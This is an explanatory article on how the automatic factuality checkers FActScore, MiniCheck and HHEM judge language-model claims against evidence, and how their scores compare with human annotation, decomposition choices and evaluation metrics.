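# FActScore, MiniCheck and HHEM: how three automatic factuality checkers work and how well they agree with people

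## What it means to check a claim against a text

Automatic factuality checkers are programs that compare a text from a language model with a body of evidence and report whether, or how far, the evidence supports it. Developers use them to measure how often a model makes things up, to rank models, and to flag doubtful statements before anyone relies on them. University and industry researchers published FActScore, one of the best-known checkers, in 2023. MiniCheck, a small model built only for checking, followed in 2024. The software company Vectara has released versions of HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) since late 2023.

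Such tools exist because checking by hand is too slow and expensive for large numbers of texts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial language models for short biographies and paid freelancers to check every statement against Wikipedia. The average biography had 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 separate pieces of information, depending on the model, and cost about $4 to check. O'Connor (2025), in *Factuality*, a set of university lecture slides, reports that checking three biographies took about 25 minutes. That is manageable for a few hundred texts, but checking the 6,500 biographies that Min and colleagues went on to score by machine would have cost about $26,000, and every new model needs another round of checking.

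One verdict per biography would have taken less work but lost most of the information, because supported and unsupported statements appear in the same answer and often in the same sentence. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. One sentence lists three television programs in which the performer Ylona Garcia had supposedly appeared, but the annotators found support only for the first. Errors also became more frequent toward the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that this is probably because the details that come first, such as nationality and profession, are more common in training data than later ones, and because an early mistake tends to lead to others. An all-or-nothing grade would give zero to both of two machine-written biographies of the actress Bridget Moynahan, although one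 had support for 66.7% of its facts and the other for 10.0%.

### Claims, evidence and entailment

A *claim* is a statement to be checked, usually one sentence of a model's output. The *evidence*, or grounding document, is the text it is checked against. Because a sentence can contain several pieces of information, some checkers first split it into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each contain one piece. This is called *decomposition*. A sentence taken out of its paragraph may also need *decontextualization*, which means rewriting it so that it can be understood on its own. For example, "She has appeared in ASAP" can't be checked until "she" is replaced with a name.

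A checker tests whether a text *entails* a claim, meaning that a typical reader of the text would conclude that the claim is true. This is looser than logical proof, since readers fill small gaps with common sense. In O'Connor's example, "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature" entails "An Irishman won a Nobel prize." Entailment runs in one direction only. Vectara notes in its documentation for HHEM that visiting Iowa entails visiting the United States, but not the reverse.

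Research on entailment traditionally sorts pairs of texts into three classes: entailment, contradiction, and neutral, where the first text leaves the second open. Factuality checkers mostly use two. A claim is *supported* if the evidence backs everything in it and *unsupported* otherwise, whether the evidence contradicts part of the claim or just doesn't mention it. *MiniCheck* (2024) merges contradiction and neutral this way, and notes that contradictions are rare in its test data. By this rule the sentence about Ylona Garcia is unsupported as a whole, even though the annotators marked four of its eight atomic facts as supported. Some researchers have added a label for partial support, but Min and colleagues objected that its definition may be subjective and can lead annotators to disagree. They preferred to split sentences into pieces small enough for a yes-or-no label.

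### Supported and true

A claim can be true but unsupported by the text it is checked against. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) call a summary "accurate but inconsistent" when it adds correct background that the original article lacks. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which announces a new version of the model, gives a realistic example. The source is a short passage about the plot and cast of the film *Boyhood*, and the summary begins by crediting Richard Linklater as director. Linklater did direct the film, but the passage names no director, so the credit is a *hallucination* in Vectara's sense, which covers any content that the supplied text does not support. Other writers use "hallucination" for factual errors in general. The narrower sense has the advantage that a program can test for it by comparing the summary with its source.

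A claim can also be false but supported by the evidence. If the evidence is the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin", it supports the claim that the capital is Berlin. The claim that the capital is Paris is then unsupported, and Vectara reports that the open version of HHEM gives it a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This narrowness is deliberate. Min and colleagues argue that whether a statement counts as true should depend on a source its users trust, partly because sources conflict and nobody has a complete list of truths to check against. A company that runs a chatbot over its own manuals has a more practical reason. It wants answers from the manuals, and an addition from elsewhere is a liability even if it sounds correct. Laban and colleagues cite earlier work which found that most of what summarizers added beyond the source was inaccurate, so little was lost by treating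 every addition as an error. That finding dates from 2020 and probably holds less well now. As models store more accurate information about the world, more of their unsupported additions should be true.

### Answers from memory and answers from a document

In the *closed-book* setting, a language model answers from memory, using only what its training stored in its parameters. The biographies in FActScore are mostly of this kind. No source text comes with the answer, so someone has to find evidence afterwards, usually by running a search for each claim. An "unsupported" verdict can therefore mean either that the claim is wrong or that the search missed the right page. Searching also adds work. According to *MiniCheck*, a single FActScore biography requires 130 to 205 comparisons, because each of its 26 to 41 facts is checked against five retrieved documents.

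In the *grounded* setting, the model receives its evidence before it writes. It may be given a document to summarize, or a search engine may fetch documents for it to use in answering a question, which is known as *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The checker therefore knows which text the answer should rest on. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper about Vectara's work, describes models that still contradict the relevant context they are given. When Vectara moved its public ranking to a harder set of articles in late 2025, HHEM flagged more than 10% of the summaries from each of several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

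Researchers long treated the two settings as separate problems. *MiniCheck* argues that both require comparing a statement with a document, and that a single tool can serve both. When there are several documents, the claim counts as supported if at least one supports it. This rule assumes that no claim needs evidence from more than one document, which held in the paper's datasets but may not hold elsewhere.

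### The earlier checkers

Checking a claim against a text comes from research on summarization, where the question was whether a summary is consistent with its article. Entailment models already existed, but they were trained on single sentences and did badly on whole documents. In one early test, such a model reached 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. Laban and colleagues attributed the poor performance to length. In their example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no basis in the article, yet an entailment model given both full texts put the probability that the article entails the summary at 0.91. Their checker, SummaC, compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the article and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. In the example these scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which exposes the unsupported sentence, and their average, 0.67, is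 the summary's score. The drawback is that a summary sentence combining two article sentences may not be fully supported by either one.

A rival approach checks a summary by generating and answering questions. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this method and entailment checking with an article that reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and a summary that says the Knicks beat the Bucks. A question-answering checker picks "the Bucks" from the summary, generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", answers it from the article ("the Rockets"), and compares the two answers. Their overlap score is only 0.20. An entailment checker also catches the error, with a best support score of 0.08. Fabbri and colleagues found that the two signals complement each other and that combining them worked better than using either alone. But question answering was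 slow. In a speed test by Laban and colleagues, two earlier question-answering checkers processed 20 to 40 documents a minute, while SummaC processed more than 400.

AlignScore, from 2023, still relied on entailment but used a wider range of training data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it as a mid-sized language model, RoBERTa, trained on data from seven kinds of task, including fact verification, paraphrase and question answering. It cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), scores each sentence of the text against every chunk, and averages the sentences' highest scores. One version of MiniCheck starts from AlignScore's trained weights. Min and colleagues name this line of work as an inspiration too, although they found that a question-based variant of their own checker did worse than asking a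 language model "True or False?"

### Three tools side by side

| | FActScore | MiniCheck | HHEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit checked | Atomic fact | Claim, usually one sentence | Whole response or summary |
| Source of evidence | Passages retrieved from a chosen knowledge source, originally Wikipedia | A document that comes with the task or from a later search | The text that the language model had to work from |
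| Model that gives the verdict | A general language model with a prompt, originally ChatGPT or a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA | A small specialized model; the best 2024 version has 770 million parameters | A specialized classifier; the open version derives from Google's T5 |
| Output | Percentage of supported facts | Supported or unsupported, from a score between 0 and 1 | A score between 0 and 1; for rankings, the share of responses below 0.5 |
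| Intended use | Comparing language models on long answers | Cheap checks of single statements in either setting | Monitoring RAG applications and ranking language models |

FActScore measures *factual precision*, the share of stated facts that are supported, but not what an answer leaves out. Its percentage is a *system-level score*, a single number that summarizes many separate verdicts for a whole language model. HHEM's hallucination rate is also a system-level score, but neither can be calculated from the other. If a model writes ten responses of ten facts each, with one unsupported fact in every response, its factual precision is 90%, while its hallucination rate is 100% if the checker makes no mistakes.

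### Measuring the checker

Researchers evaluate a checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels. MiniCheck and HHEM produce scores, so a *threshold* must first convert each score into a verdict. The usual threshold is 0.5, which Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a comparison of two HHEM versions, also uses. Given "I am in California" as evidence, the open HHEM scores "I am in United States" at 0.65, which passes. With the sentences swapped, the score is 0.13, which fails. A threshold of 0.7 would wrongly reject the first pair. Laban and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each dataset on labeled examples. *MiniCheck* keeps it fixed in its main results, on the grounds that a checker should work on new material without tuning.

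Now take 100 claims, of which people have judged 80 supported and 20 unsupported, and a checker with these verdicts:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 supported claims | 76 | 4 |
| 20 unsupported claims | 10 | 10 |

The checker is right 86 times, so its accuracy is 86%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a program which accepts everything would get 80%. The two rows are more informative. The *true-positive rate*, the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, is 76/80, or 95%. The *true-negative rate*, the share of unsupported claims that it catches, is 10/20, or 50%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the two:

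½ × (76/80 + 10/20) = ½ × (95% + 50%) = 72.5%

The program that accepts everything scores 100% on the first row and 0% on the second, so its average is 50%, the same as guessing. Laban and colleagues chose this measure because the share of consistent summaries in their six datasets ranged from about 7% to 91%, so the same plain accuracy score would have meant something different in each dataset.

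Balanced accuracy includes a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. In the example, one missed unsupported claim lowers the score as much as four wrongly rejected supported ones, simply because there are four times as many supported claims. A stricter checker that accepts only 60 of the 80 supported claims but catches 16 of the 20 unsupported ones has a lower accuracy (76%) and a higher balanced accuracy (77.5%). It is probably the better tool for a medical chatbot, but it may not be for an application where a person has to investigate each rejection.

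Precision, recall and F1 depend on which class counts as "positive". Recall is the share of positive items that the checker identifies, precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If supported is the positive class, the checker in the table has a precision of 88.4%, a recall of 95% and an F1 of 91.6%. If unsupported is the positive class, the same verdicts give a precision of 71.4%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 58.8%. Balanced accuracy is 72.5% either way.

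LLM-AggreFact, the collection of human-labeled claims that accompanied MiniCheck, counts supported claims as positive, whereas Vectara counts hallucinations as positive. For one set of summaries, Vectara lists the open HHEM with a recall of 31.9%, meaning that the model caught 31.9% of the hallucinated summaries. Its listed balanced accuracy of 64.4% implies that it also accepted about 97% of the summaries without hallucinations. Under LLM-AggreFact's convention, the same verdicts would give a recall of about 97%.

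## How FActScore counts supported facts in a long answer

Min and colleagues define FActScore first for a single response. If y is the response, A(y) the list of atomic facts in it and C the knowledge source, then

f(y) = (number of facts in A(y) that C supports) / (number of facts in A(y))

A language model M responds to many prompts x, and its score is the mean over the prompts that it answers:

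FActScore(M) = E[ f(M(x)) | M responds to x ]

E stands for the average over responses, so each response counts equally, however many facts it contains. Suppose a model writes one biography with 10 facts, all supported, and another with 40 facts, half of them supported. Its score is the mean of 100% and 50%, which is 75%, although only 30 of its 50 facts (60%) are supported. The vertical bar means "given that", and the condition after it excludes prompts the model declined to answer, so a refusal doesn't count as a failure.

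The definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that every fact in a response carries the same weight, and that the source does not contain conflicting or overlapping information. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. A biography consists mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia is fairly consistent with itself, although it gave two different years for the start of Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See. Equal weight is more a convention than an assumption about the world, since few readers would consider a wrong nationality and a wrong minor award equally serious. Min and colleagues consider the score unsuitable for nuanced or debatable material, or for sources that often contradict each other.

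### Scoring three systems by hand

Min and colleagues first calculated the score by hand. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world, and gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered without a search engine, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with one.

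One group of annotators divided the biographies into atomic facts. To save time they started from a draft by InstructGPT, which they often changed: they split its facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. (What should count as one fact is a dispute of its own.) Freelancers with fact-checking experience then compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The results, with refusals as a fourth category, were:

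| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | No answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI's result was surprising because a system with a search engine could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues looked at 30 of its unsupported facts. In a third of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted a particular word, such as a date. For example, PerplexityAI gave the wrong year for the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship. Others were opinions that it had copied from Wikipedia as if they were facts. Citations appeared in 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so having a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

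ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's fell by half even though it uses a search engine. A FActScore therefore depends heavily on the list of names, so scores from different lists are hard to compare.

### What happens to irrelevant facts

The sentence about Ylona Garcia's three television programs shows how the "irrelevant" label works. The annotators sorted its eight atomic facts as follows:

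| Label | Number | What the facts state |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 4 | Garcia has been on several TV shows; one of them was *ASAP*; *ASAP* is a television program; its name is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* |
| Not supported | 2 | Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera*; Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* |
| Irrelevant | 2 | Each of these last two programs is a TV show (one fact per program) |

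*Maalaala Mo Kaya* may well be a TV show, but that fact belongs in the biography only if Garcia appeared in the show. The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%, rather than 4/6, because the definition divides by all the facts in the response, including irrelevant ones. The published percentages confirm this. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts, and 50.0/85.8 gives its score of 58.3%.

Counting irrelevant facts against a system has a large effect on the scores. Without those facts, InstructGPT would score roughly 49%, ChatGPT 65% and PerplexityAI 85%. PerplexityAI would gain the most because it often copied search results about something or someone else. Asked about John Estes, one system described the actor William Estes, and the annotators marked all four facts in the sentence as irrelevant. Sentences with no bearing on the prompt appeared in 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies but in only 0.5%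 of InstructGPT's and 1.3% of ChatGPT's. The rule seems right, since accurate information about the wrong person is of no use to the reader. It is harsher in the Garcia sentence, where it counts two facts against the system for each wrong program instead of one.

The automatic version leaves out this part of the human procedure. The source code that Min (2023) released has only two labels for a fact, supported and not supported. If a checker accepts "*Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show" because it is true, the sentence's score rises to 5/8, even if all the checker's other verdicts match the annotators'.

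### The automatic estimator

The automatic version first splits the response into sentences, then prompts InstructGPT to break each sentence into independent facts. The prompt includes eight examples, seven that are fixed and one chosen because its wording is most similar to the new sentence. One example, about a producer who has worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift, lists both "He has worked with Willie Nelson" and "Willie Nelson is an artist" as facts, which leads the model to split sentences very finely. The program then tries to remove duplicates and any fact with a date or number that was not in the sentence.

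FActScore then searches for evidence, by default in a copy of English Wikipedia from April 1, 2023, which it cuts into passages of up to 256 tokens. For each fact, it retrieves the five passages closest in meaning from the page about the person in question. The search method makes little difference. When Min and colleagues used BM25 instead, a standard method based on shared words, accuracy on single facts changed by less than one point.

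A second language model labels each fact as supported or not. Its prompt contains an instruction to answer a question about the named person from the context, followed by the five passages, the fact, and the words "True or False?" Because the prompt names the person, a fact that begins with "He" is usually clear enough without rewriting. Min and colleagues used two models, ChatGPT and a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with extra training on following instructions. With LLaMA, the program compares the model's scores for "True" and "False" as the next word. ChatGPT did not provide such scores, so the program searches its reply for the two words. If both appear, the program uses the later one. If neither appears, the program accepts the fact unless the reply contains "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information", so a vague reply can count as support.

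The program can also run an optional check with a different kind of model, which predicts missing words. It hides each significant word of the fact in turn and estimates, from three passages on the person's page, how likely that exact word is to fill the gap. A word that appears nowhere in the passages gets a probability of zero. The program averages the probabilities and rejects the fact unless the average is above 0.3. Min and colleagues give the example "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian". LLaMA accepted this even when given the passages, apparently because of the name. A passage described Oboh as a Canadian architect, and the optional check rejected the fact. The program runs this check only on facts that the language model has already accepted, so it can lower a score but never raise it.

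On the package's official page, Min and colleagues estimate that running FActScore costs about $1 in fees per 100 sentences. ChatGPT's biographies average 7.9 sentences, so scoring one would cost about eight cents, compared with $4 for human annotation.

### How close the estimates come to the human scores

Min and colleagues tested the estimator on the biographies that people had already scored. Their "error rate" is the difference between the estimated score and the human one, in percentage points. It is not the share of facts that the checker gets wrong. The table gives each estimate with its error in brackets:

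| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA, no passages | 49.6 (7.1) | 50.5 (7.8) | 36.8 (34.7) |
| LLaMA with passages | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| LLaMA with passages and masked-word check | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1 (39.6) | 90.1 (31.7) | 74.8 (3.3) |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
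| ChatGPT with passages and masked-word check | 37.3 (5.2) | 53.6 (4.7) | 62.8 (8.7) |
| Random verdicts | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |

The evidence clearly matters. Without passages, ChatGPT accepted 90.1% of the facts in its own biographies, although people found support for only 58.3%.

No single variant keeps its error below 2 points for all three systems, although the paper's abstract reports an error rate below 2%. LLaMA with the masked-word check is within 2 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but is off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with passages is within 1 point for PerplexityAI but is off by 5.1 and 6.8 for the other two. Staying below 2 points for all three requires picking the best variant for each system, which is possible only when the human scores are already known. A new model has no human score, so the average errors of the two recommended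 variants are a better guide: 3.9 points for LLaMA with the masked-word check and 4.2 for ChatGPT with passages.

The last row of the table suggests that even those averages may overstate the estimator's accuracy. Random verdicts come within 8.3 points of the human score for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT, because those scores are near 50%. That is not much worse than using ChatGPT with passages as the checker, which gives errors of 5.1 and 6.8 points. A small error on a system whose human score is near 50% is therefore weak evidence that a checker can tell supported facts from unsupported ones.

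Min and colleagues also measured how well each variant judges single facts. They used F1 with unsupported facts as the positive class. By this measure the order changes:

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| LLaMA with passages and masked-word check | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| LLaMA with passages | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |

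ChatGPT with passages checks single facts most accurately for all three systems. But the overall score it gives ChatGPT's biographies is off by 6.8 points, while the score from the LLaMA variant with the masked-word check, which is less accurate on single facts, is off by only 0.4.

This is possible because opposite mistakes cancel out in a total. A wrongly accepted fact raises the estimate and a wrongly rejected one lowers it, so

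estimated score − true score = (wrongly accepted − wrongly rejected) / all facts

If an answer contains 100 facts and 60 are supported, its true score is 60%. A lenient checker that accepts all 60 supported facts and 8 of the 40 unsupported ones makes 8 mistakes. Its F1 on unsupported facts is 88.9%, but it estimates the score at 68%, which is 8 points too high. A less accurate checker that accepts 12 unsupported facts and rejects 12 supported ones makes 24 mistakes and has an F1 of 70%, but its estimate is exactly 60% because the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

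Like the lenient checker, ChatGPT erred mostly by accepting unsupported facts. LLaMA alone was even more lenient with the biographies by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and adding the masked-word check, which can only reject facts, brought its scores down to about the right level. For PerplexityAI's biographies, LLaMA's estimate was already within 0.1 points of the human score, and adding the check made it 9.9 points too low. LLaMA's F1 on these biographies was 51.1, so its close match to the human score was largely luck. F1 is the measure to use when choosing a checker to flag or correct individual statements, because errors that cancel out in the overall score still leave individual statements misjudged.

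There is little evidence about how well FActScore works on text other than biographies. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarize ten research papers on language processing and checked the answers against an archive of such papers. The estimator gave a score of 73.6%, again higher than the human score, which was 66.2%. A test with ten prompts shows only that the method can be run on other material.

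The estimator is meant for comparing language models, and it does better at this. Both recommended variants put the three original systems in the right order. Min and colleagues then used them to score twelve language models on biographies of 500 other people, and the two variants' scores had a correlation of 0.99 (1 is a perfect linear relationship). They advise users to run both variants and report the correlation. Even with such a high correlation, the scores themselves can differ widely. GPT-4 got 73.1% from the ChatGPT variant and 59.9% from the LLaMA variant. The variants can also rank models with similar scores differently. GPT-4 was 1.5 points ahead of ChatGPT according to one variant and 0.5 points behind according to the other.

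### Omissions, refusals and short answers

A biography can have a high FActScore and still leave out the main point. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that covers her parents, her exclusion from the line of succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, but not how she returned to the succession and became queen.

FActScore does not penalize omissions, so writing less can protect a model's score. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna scored almost the same with the ChatGPT variant, 47.7% and 46.6%, but Alpaca's biographies had 16.6 facts on average and Vicuna's had 50.9. An Alpaca biography therefore had roughly 8 supported facts and 9 unsupported ones, while a Vicuna biography had about 24 supported and 27 unsupported. Whether the shorter or longer biography is preferable depends on whether anyone will check the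 facts.

Refusals have a similar effect. Scores are much lower for obscure people, so a model that declines to write about them leaves its worst answers out of the average. ChatGPT refused 14.2% of the prompts and scored 15.8 points higher than InstructGPT, which almost never refused. If every refusal counted as zero, the gap would be only 7.7 points (50.0% and 42.3%). But that would penalize refusals too heavily, since admitting ignorance is better than inventing a biography. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the response rate and the average number of facts next to the score. *KARLA* (2026), a paper on connecting language models to a knowledge base, follows part of this advice by reporting the number of claims.

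The released package deals with brevity in a way that the published formula does not. It multiplies the score of each response by a length penalty, which a release note reproduced by Safety CLI compares to the one in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. With n facts in the response and a setting called gamma, the multiplier is

exp(1 − gamma/n) if n is at most gamma, and 1 otherwise

By default, gamma is 10 facts, or about two sentences, and FActScore penalizes responses with fewer. A response with eight facts keeps 78% of its score, one with five keeps 37%, and one with three keeps 10%, even if every fact is correct. Responses with ten or more facts are not penalized, and extra facts earn no bonus. Min and colleagues say the penalty would not usually change a ranking unless some systems consistently give very short answers. The package's "score" field includes the penalty, and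 a separate field holds the score without it. Two researchers can therefore publish different FActScores for the same answers, so a comparison is safe only if both state which penalty setting they used.

The package does not detect refusals by default either. Unless users turn detection on or remove refusals themselves, the program may split "I could not find this person" into facts and score it as a very short biography. In Min's code, the general-purpose detector looks for responses that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain the words "provide more", so it misses refusals worded any other way. Because models refuse in different ways, the package's official page advises users to write their own detection rule.

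Later researchers added a measure of completeness. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one called F1@K, where K is the number of supported facts expected in a good answer. Recall@K is the number of supported facts divided by K, with a maximum of 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and Recall@K. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, set K to 19, the median number of claims in the responses they compared. With K at 19, an answer with 10 facts, all supported, has a precision of 100% but an F1@K of 69%. An answer with 20 facts, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 80% and an F1@K of 82%, so it ranks below the shorter answer on FActScore but above it on F1@K.

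F1@K would not have detected the gap in the life of Mary I, however, because it counts any supported fact toward K, even a trivial one. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by taking reference facts from a source text, weighting them by relevance and importance instead of equally, and measuring how many of them the answer covers. This requires a person or a model to make additional judgments about which facts matter.

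### Replacing the models of 2023

FActScore's original estimator depends on models that are no longer available. Min's code uses text-davinci-003, a version of InstructGPT, to split sentences into facts, and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to check them. OpenAI told developers to replace text-davinci-003 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by January 4, 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, now also includes that replacement, with a shutdown date of September 28, 2026, and gpt-3.5-turbo, with a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. The LLaMA variant has the same problem because it also needs InstructGPT to split sentences, and Lage and Ostermann (2025) note in *OpenFActScore* that the original LLaMA weights are hard to obtain.

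Replacing the model used in a procedure can change the results. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), which introduced a variant of FActScore, compared GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT for extracting and grouping facts. The scores changed slightly, and the ranking of the three language models tested stayed the same.

Lage and Ostermann rebuilt the estimator to work with any model from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and tried Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo. To test splitting, they compared each model's atomic facts with the human-edited ones from 2023, using a measure of similarity in meaning. Gemma (0.867) and Olmo (0.864) did best. To test checking, they gave the models human-edited facts and compared the resulting scores with the human ones. Gemma's errors for the three original systems were 6.3, 1.7 and 4.2 points, a total of 12.2. The 2023 variants did about as well,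 with totals of 11.7 for LLaMA with the masked-word check and 12.7 for ChatGPT with passages. Olmo was a poor checker despite splitting well, and overestimated the three systems' scores by 24.6, 20.1 and 10.9 points.

They settled on Olmo for splitting, because its training data and methods are public, and Gemma for checking. They then scored the old biographies by ten of the twelve language models again. Six of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

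| Language model | Original, ChatGPT variant | Original, LLaMA variant | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 | 30.0 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

OpenFActScore's correlation with both original variants is above 0.99, and it ranks the ten models in the same order as the ChatGPT variant, but its scores are much lower. On the same biographies, GPT-4 scores 23 points lower than with the ChatGPT variant and almost 10 points lower than with the LLaMA variant. Gemma probably didn't cause the drop, because it slightly overestimated both InstructGPT and ChatGPT when given human-edited facts. Olmo's splitting is a more likely cause. A model that scores 50% on OpenFActScore is very different from one that scores 50% on the original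 FActScore, so a new result is only comparable with others from the same version.

The correlation of 0.99 also comes from favorable conditions. The ten models ranged from very weak to the best of early 2023, and almost any sensible checker will rank models that far apart correctly. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used OpenFActScore for a harder comparison. They had 18 language models write about scientific concepts and checked the answers against survey articles, with the length penalty on and a different model extracting the claims. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.1%, and Perplexity's Sonar scored lowest, at 58.0%. For eight of the models they also calculated VeriScore, a similar measure that uses Google Search results as evidence and rewards completeness. The correlation between OpenFActScore and VeriScore was only 0.22 across 15,000 individual answers from the six models with results on every measure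 in the study. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think the different evidence is the most likely reason. Some of the gap from 0.99 must also come from comparing single answers, which are noisier than averages over hundreds of answers.

Other researchers have kept the name or the prompts but changed most of the procedure. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a FActScore in which DeepSeek-V3 splits each answer into facts and checks them against the matching Wikipedia article. The questions cover Wikipedia topics in general, not only people. Each fact is labelled supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and the score is again the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts.

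OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) takes only the biography prompts from FActScore. OpenAI's o3 model lists the factual claims that are relevant to the prompt, then searches the web and marks each one true, false or unsure. The result is an error rate. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 3.7% on these prompts and o3 had 24.2%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With web access, the rates were 1.0% and 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Subtracting 3.7 from 100 does not give a score comparable with GPT-4's 73.1%, because OpenAI's procedure leaves out irrelevant claims and accepts evidence from anywhere on the web, while the original FActScore counts irrelevant facts as failures and accepts only the person's Wikipedia page. OpenAI plans to shut down that version of o3 on December 11, 2026, after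 which the measurement could not be repeated with the same grader.

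## How splitting text into claims changes the score

A FActScore is a percentage of facts, so it depends on what counts as one fact. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate this with several ways of splitting the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. Two of the splits would score as follows:

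| Split | Atomic facts | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Babbage was a French mathematician; Babbage was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Fine | Babbage was a mathematician; Babbage was a philosopher; Babbage was a food critic; Babbage was French | 2 of 4 | 50% |

A careless splitter that extracted only "Babbage was a mathematician" would raise the score to 100%.

The coarse split, which puts more details in each fact, scores lower because one wrong detail makes the whole fact unsupported. Suppose each detail has an independent 80% chance of being supported by the evidence. Facts with one detail then score 80% on average, facts with two score 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and facts with three score 51%. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because wrong details tend to occur together.

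People often want larger or smaller facts than a machine produces. The FActScore annotators split 18% of InstructGPT's facts and merged 34%. Most facts could be split further. When Wanner and colleagues ran several splitters on a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, none separated the month, day and year, although a writer could get any one of these wrong.

### Different splitters, different scores

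To measure the effect on real text, Wanner and colleagues took the biographies of 500 people that 12 language models had written for the FActScore study. They kept the texts and the checker (LLaMA with the masked-word check) fixed and changed only the splitter. Six splitters were prompts for a version of GPT-3.5. The seventh relied on PredPatt, a program that extracts statements from a sentence's grammatical structure, and used GPT-3.5 only to turn them into fluent English. Four of the seven show the range:

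| Splitter | Facts per biography | Average score | GPT-4's score | Facts that follow from the original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 97.2% |
| Prompt from WiCE, an entailment dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 98.1% |
| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 96.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 86.0% |

The choice of prompt had a modest effect. Averages ranged from 33.0% to 35.3% across the six prompts, and GPT-4 ranked first with every prompt, although its score varied by five points. A lead of two or three points therefore means little unless both scores come from the same splitter. The number of facts had surprisingly little effect. The WiCE prompt and Wanner and colleagues' own prompt gave the same average, although one produced more than twice as many facts as the other.

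PredPatt changed the scores much more, lowering the average by about ten points and moving GPT-4 from first place to third, behind ChatGPT and the largest Alpaca model. Many of the facts it extracted were distorted. For example, it turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." FActScore counts these mistakes against the language model, although the splitter made them.

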